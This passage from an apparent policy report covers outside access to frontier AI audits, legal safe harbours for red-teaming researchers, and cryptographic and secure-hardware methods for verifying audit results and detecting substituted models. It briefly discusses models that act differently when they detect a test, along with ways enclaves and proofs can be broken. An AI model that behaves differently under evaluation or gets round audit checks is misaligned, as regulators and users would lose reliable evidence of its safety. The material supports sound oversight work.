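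Deeper access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern in a study of how to speed up AI research, but the redactions leave readers less able to check a better-informed verdict. METR could at least list the important evidence it was unable to discuss.

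A House of Commons committee was refused, as competitors were. Its chair wrote to Anthropic in November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A supervised reading on Anthropic's premises might have met the committee's needs with little risk of helping a rival.

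Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a more basic worry about confidential checks. It argues that companies do not yet make standard claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, a private verdict depends heavily on which experts took part in the review. This is a good reason to prefer publication wherever secrecy isn't clearly necessary, but confidential review can still be useful. For example, METR's reviewers noticed weak monitoring and a miscounted answer without any agreed theory of misalignment.

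### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and test closed models as ordinary customers. The developer may close the account of a researcher who checks whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, because that researcher looks much like someone who wants to make one. Its terms of use may also forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and about copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks.

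Outside researchers have only partial legal protection. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has directed prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers research on bias or dangerous advice. In 2024 the government refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. State whistleblower rules do not protect outsiders who test a developer's model.

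Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies make two promises. The first is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The second is not to suspend those researchers' accounts, perhaps with a university or other independent body confirming who is a genuine researcher. The second promise may matter more in practice, because companies can close an account in seconds and rarely sue. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators in their report for California, but SB 53 did not create one.

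A safe harbour needs conditions, or criminals would claim its protection when caught. Reasonable conditions would require researchers to avoid harming real users, report dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing, and leave out details that would help an attacker. The developer should have a fixed period to respond, so that it can't use the duty to report to suppress the findings.

Researchers who download a model need much less protection, because they have no account to lose and the developer can't see their tests. But if the licence forbids certain uses and a researcher removes the model's refusals in order to measure its dangerous abilities, the developer might argue that the research breaks the licence. An explicit exception for safety testing would be a simple fix.

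### Who is left out

A safe harbour protects people who use the access they already have. It doesn't give them logs, unreleased models or conversations with staff, which companies still offer only by invitation. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies' own access programmes could favour certain researchers and were no substitute for independent work.

The invitations of late 2026 went to a small group. METR is on both companies' lists, so anything its methods miss could affect what the public learns about both. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they don't help researchers who study discrimination or children's safety. Journalists, foreign universities and a company's harshest critics are also unlikely to be invited. Companies have sensible reasons to start small, since each additional person increases the risk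 of a leak and few people have the necessary expertise. But a company that chooses its examiners can leave out those whose findings it fears, and it can do this without ever rejecting a report.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, offers another model. Researchers apply to a national authority, which checks their independence, purpose and data security. The platform must then provide the data unless it can justify an exception. Under a similar procedure for frontier AI, a regulator could approve a project on a topic such as monitoring failures, and the developer could still insist that researchers query the data remotely or read it on site. This would be slower than a private agreement and would need officials who understood the requests.

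Reliable results depend on more than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. Invited evaluators could publish their methods and, where it is safe, run the same tests on open-weight models. Other researchers could then check whether the methods work, even without access to the closed model.

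## Checking a confidential model with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Evaluators who work inside a company still depend on its cooperation, and everyone else has to trust the evaluators. Secure hardware and cryptography can replace some of this trust, but only for claims about a computation, such as a model's score on a test.

Suppose an auditor has written 500 questions about pathogens to test a model. The developer won't share the model's weights, and the auditor won't share the questions because the developer could train the model on them. Customers also want to know that the model answering them is the one that passed the test, not a cheaper substitute.

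Giving auditors access through an API protects the model's weights but can expose the auditors' questions. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that auditors with private tests have to trust whoever runs the model not to keep their data. Many providers promise "zero data retention", but customers can't check that the software complies. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests that were not supposed to be retained. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies, then stopped offering 125 hosted models for such requests.

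### Hashes, keys and enclaves

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model. This commits the developer to that model, because it can't later produce a different one with the same hash.

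In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can scramble a message, but only the holder of the matching secret key can unscramble it. With digital signatures, only the holder of the secret key can sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and can sign an attestation, a statement identifying which code and data the enclave loaded and what result it produced. The signing key is built into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes the means to check the signatures.

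### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these tools so that the developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other or the owner of the machine. The protocol works as follows:

1. A cloud machine starts an enclave from a published software image. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, and the secret one never leaves it.
2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, then signs an attestation that contains those hashes and the enclave's public key. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the published image. If everything matches, they know that the key belongs to an enclave running that software.
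3. The developer encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the questions and the code that runs and scores the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both uploads and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, a sealed area that keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the enclave. The code outputs one combined result, such as a score.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the audit files, and the chip signs a second attestation that links those hashes to the result. The enclave publishes the result and the attestation in a public log, then shuts down.
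6. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave fetches the attestation from the log. The developer uploads the model again, and the enclave stops if the hash is different. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with an attestation that links the model, prompt, reply and audit result.

The customer can keep the last attestation and show it to a regulator if the reply turns out to be dangerous. The developer could not then plausibly deny that its audited model produced the reply.

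Publishing only one combined result also protects the weights from a dishonest auditor, whose code could otherwise copy them into its output. A score out of 500 holds only about nine bits of information, while even a heavily compressed model with 8 billion parameters is about 32 billion bits.

The public sees only the hash of the audit code, so code that printed "pass" for every model would still produce a valid attestation. The protocol therefore has the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and questions beforehand, and everyone else has to trust the regulator to reject a bad test.

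### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time ran only on ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same tests on ordinary processors without an enclave and on a GPU.

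| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The paper gives the enclave's overhead relative to a GPU as 21.7-fold, but that figure is the ratio of the ordinary processor's price without an enclave to the GPU's price. The enclave's price was about 48 times the GPU's. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave itself slowed the processor by only about 10%, though it more than doubled the price because it needed a larger machine.

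The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers used a version that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This compression, called quantization, probably explains part of the lower accuracy. The protocol lets an enclave compress a model and attest that the compressed version came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The full model might have dangerous abilities that a test of the compressed version would miss, so a safety audit should use the full model whenever possible.

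### Enclaves on graphics processors

Newer GPUs can be part of an enclave, which removes most of the slowdown. The main processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after software has checked both attestations. From then on, the hardware encrypts all data sent between the processor and the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version on suitable GPUs might have an overhead as small as five-fold. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a far smaller overhead in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran models on the same machine with and without the protection, and found that it reduced output by 1–3% with well-configured software. The loss was about 1.5% for a model with 229 billion parameters running on four Nvidia B200 chips. If a 3% overhead applied to the GPU price in the table, 100,000 tokens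 would cost less than 12.4 cents.

Standard software did much worse, losing 30–40% in some configurations. The calculations ran at full speed, but every command to the GPU had to cross an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test, producing one token for each of eight requests required about 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. Bundling all the commands into one package reduced the slowdown to 4%.

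*EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on Nvidia's H200 was high for short inputs and small batches, and fell as both grew. An audit can send hundreds of questions at once, so its overhead should be near the low end of the range.

Memory is also less of an obstacle than it was. Eight B200 chips together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, would take up about 0.82 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, so it should fit in one protected machine without drastic compression. Spreading a model over several machines would be harder, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure that case.

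Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology adds little overhead, though Nvidia reports similar results. They measured only that overhead and did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

### Proving a test result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs, and it doesn't rely on a special chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of using such proofs to evaluate many types of model. The developer first publishes a hash of its weights. It then runs the test and generates a proof that weights with that hash produced the published answers.

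It may seem impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it, but there is a simple case where anyone can. Suppose a computer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C, and each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication in the usual way takes a trillion steps. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

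This check takes about 300 million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere and the arithmetic uses a suitable set of about two billion values, a check with a random r will miss the error at most about once in two billion tries. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying tables in this way. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks, cover the model's other operations, and work from commitments to the tables. In the zero-knowledge versions, random masking hides the weights from the checker.

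The random numbers must be generated after the developer has committed to its answers, or the developer could choose wrong answers that pass the check. Proof systems usually calculate the numbers from a hash of everything the developer has committed to.

South and colleagues also let developers choose what to publish. The simplest option is to publish a proof for each answer, but rivals could use the answers to train a copy of the model. A further proof can cover the overall score and hide the individual answers. This protects the developer better, but outsiders can no longer check for problems hidden by the overall score, such as a face-recognition model working much better on white men than on other people.

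A proof also protects the auditor's test questions less well than an enclave does, because the developer runs the test itself and sees them. An auditor can limit the damage by withholding the questions until the developer has published the model's hash. The developer then can't train that model on the questions, but it could train the next one on them, so the auditor would need new questions for each model.

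### From a tiny model to 400 billion parameters

In 2024 these proofs were too slow for any language model large enough to be useful. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters. Proving one token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file. At that rate, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer, would have taken the same machine 16 days. Checking the proof of one token took less than three seconds.

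Another 2024 system, zkLLM, could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one zkLLM run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a different system and compares the two. The researchers used different hardware and proved different amounts of text, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

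| System | Largest language model proved | Reported proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for one run | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

FlashProve's model is Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token. One proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and, by default, checks only the token right after that window. This suits multiple-choice tests. If each question fitted in one window, a single H100 chip could prove the answers to 500 questions in about 77 minutes. For longer replies, an optional setting checks every token, but to a looser standard.

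Proofs remain far more expensive than enclaves. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove, or about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens. A developer could afford to prove the answers in a 500-question audit, but not every reply to millions of customers.

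### Proofs about a slightly different model

Language models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server handles together. A proof needs calculations that give exactly the same result every time. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

The replacement behaves a little differently. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original predicted the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia text. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the score fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%. FlashProve's version of Maverick chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

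If a company proves a test result for the whole-number version but serves the original, the proof does not cover the model its customers use. The company could serve the whole-number version, but customers would get slightly worse answers. To avoid this choice, Song (2026) proposes in *FlashProve-Next* that the provider run its model as usual, commit to a record of the calculation, and then prove that randomly chosen pieces are correct within normal rounding error.

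This system is less mature. Its main complete demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds on a GPU, and Song has not yet proved that this version hides everything it should. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model used weights that were already public. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the measured computation and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, would fail the check because they affect nearly all of the computation.

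### How to catch a substituted model

A provider has many ways to cut costs without telling customers. Song lists using smaller models, compressing weights, skipping layers, shortening conversations, reducing reasoning and reusing old answers to similar questions. A provider could do these things only at busy times, which would make them harder to notice.

A customer can test whether a provider is running the advertised model by sending it questions and comparing the scores. Suppose the advertised model gets 80% right and a cheaper one gets 75%. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, about 250 questions are enough to distinguish the gap from chance. If it uses the cheaper model for only one request in ten, the average falls by half a percentage point, and the tester needs about 25,000 questions. A provider that recognised the tester could also send all of that tester's questions to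 the advertised model.

Fingerprinting is more sensitive. The provider publishes a compact record of the model's internal values as the model generates text, and a checker reruns the text to see whether they match. The checker needs the weights, the full text, including any hidden instructions, and sometimes the random numbers used to choose the words. Ordinary customers of a closed model have none of these. An auditor with white-box access could have them all, and so could anyone checking an open-weight model, if the provider supplied the text and the random numbers.

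*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a faster check for customers who don't have the weights. The provider commits to all the values inside the model, and the checker picks a random path through the network and verifies only the values along it. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also has to include the weights along the path, which makes the method poorly suited to a model whose weights are secret.

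*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check on the model's output scores to methods that already hide a user's data. On Llama-2-7B, one version is about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method, but its guarantees are weaker.

South and colleagues suggest asking for full proofs only occasionally. The provider answers at once and keeps a record, and the customer or an auditor can later demand a proof that the committed model produced a particular reply. If the provider had used another model for 10% of its replies, 50 random challenges would have about a 0.5% chance of missing every substitution. If it had done so for 1% of replies, the chance would be about 60%. The provider must not know in advance which replies will be challenged, and someone has to pay for the proofs.

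A valid proof can leave parts of the process unchecked. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it picks words, and its proof remains valid if the provider cuts a reply short. Sable checks both the random choices and whether the reply is complete. A provider that commits only to the weights can still change the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, so Song's system commits to those as well.

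### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

A published hash can confirm that a downloaded open-weight model is the file an auditor tested. But most people use large models through a hosting company, and a hash on the developer's website doesn't show which model that company has loaded.

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for the weights by three-quarters, so a host can save a lot of money by compressing a model. The host could also load a fine-tuned version or add its own instructions. The developer may never find out, and the audit result would not apply to the altered version.

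Outsiders have more ways to check a host of an open-weight model than the provider of a closed one, because they have the weights. An independent laboratory could buy replies and rerun a sample, allowing for small rounding differences. Sable also suits open-weight models. Solberg estimates that its proofs would reveal a model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which would be disastrous for a closed developer but doesn't matter when the weights are public. Anyone can calculate the commitment from the published file and use it to check the host's proofs. However, the host would have to serve the whole-number version, and each proof for the 32-billion-parameter model is at least 135 megabytes.

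An enclave is probably the better choice for everyday use. The host's enclave would load the public file, compare its hash with the audited one and attest to the match, adding a few per cent to the cost. The original developer doesn't have to help, so a bank could require this check in its contract with the host. Without such a requirement, a host that compresses its models has no reason to offer it.

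### Claims about training

A test of a finished model can't establish whether its training passed a legal compute threshold. In principle, a developer could train inside enclaves and have the hardware attest to the amount of computation. Asad and Grunseid found that this protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, because chips exchange more encrypted data during training than when a model answers questions. On a $300 million training budget, a similar slowdown could add more than $30 million, far more than the estimated cost of even the deepest audit.

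Cryptographic proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, a challenge covering 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds to prove, not counting the time to commit to the weights. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, so a developer could prove only a tiny sample. No method can reveal a training run on computers the developer didn't disclose.

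### Trust in chips

An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker. Anyone who stole the chip maker's signing keys, or a government that forced the company to misuse them, could forge attestations for audits that never took place. In the prototype, Amazon supplied the secure hardware and also owned the machines.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But the developer must then upload the weights to several enclaves, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. A developer worried mostly about theft will therefore prefer one maker, even if a regulator worried mostly about fraud prefers several. Some developers have little choice of hardware, and Song notes that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two widely used alternatives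 to Nvidia's chips.

Researchers have also broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, interrupt the processor at chosen moments, or give it false information about where data is stored. A manufacturer can often fix such flaws with a software update, though this can't recover weights that have already leaked. Because attestations identify the software version, auditors can reject machines that lack the fix.

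Physical access makes attacks easier, so a developer shouldn't host the audit on its own machines. A cloud company that competes with neither side is a better choice, although the leading cloud companies also build or invest in AI models. The machine's owner can always switch it off. In the Attestable Audits protocol, the enclave publishes its first attestation before anyone uploads a model, so if an audit were interrupted, the public log would contain a record of its start but no result. The cause might be an innocent crash, but an auditor could ask about it.

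Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on chip makers, but they do depend on mathematical assumptions and on software that could contain mistakes. FlashProve reduces the risk of software mistakes by proving the security of its method in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It tests the programs that produce the zero-knowledge proofs but does not verify them in the same way.

### What a correct result can still miss

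South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Proving the score on a poor test, such as the written pathogen test in the earlier audit example, doesn't make it a better test. Enclaves have an advantage here because audit code could, in principle, go beyond asking the model questions and examine its internal values or retrain a copy to look for hidden abilities, while the weights stay in the enclave. A zero-knowledge proof of the same work would require far more computation.

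Models that behave differently during tests are a harder problem. An attestation can confirm that the same weights answered the auditor and the customer, but the same weights can respond differently if the model detects a test. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but it doesn't make them look like ordinary requests. An auditor could build the test from real conversations, which the enclave would keep confidential. This might help, though a model might still detect that a request for help with a pathogen is unusual.

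A model that is safe in a test can also be dangerous in a product. A chatbot that can only write text becomes riskier when a company connects it to email, a bank account or laboratory equipment. An audit of the weights doesn't cover these connections unless the auditor includes them in the test.

A computer can check evidence of some facts about procedure. If the public log records times reliably, it can show that a test on a particular model finished before the model's release, which would expose a developer that ran a promised test only after release. But the log can't show whether a manager read the result, whether staff felt free to object, or whether the developer tested a more dangerous model and never mentioned it.
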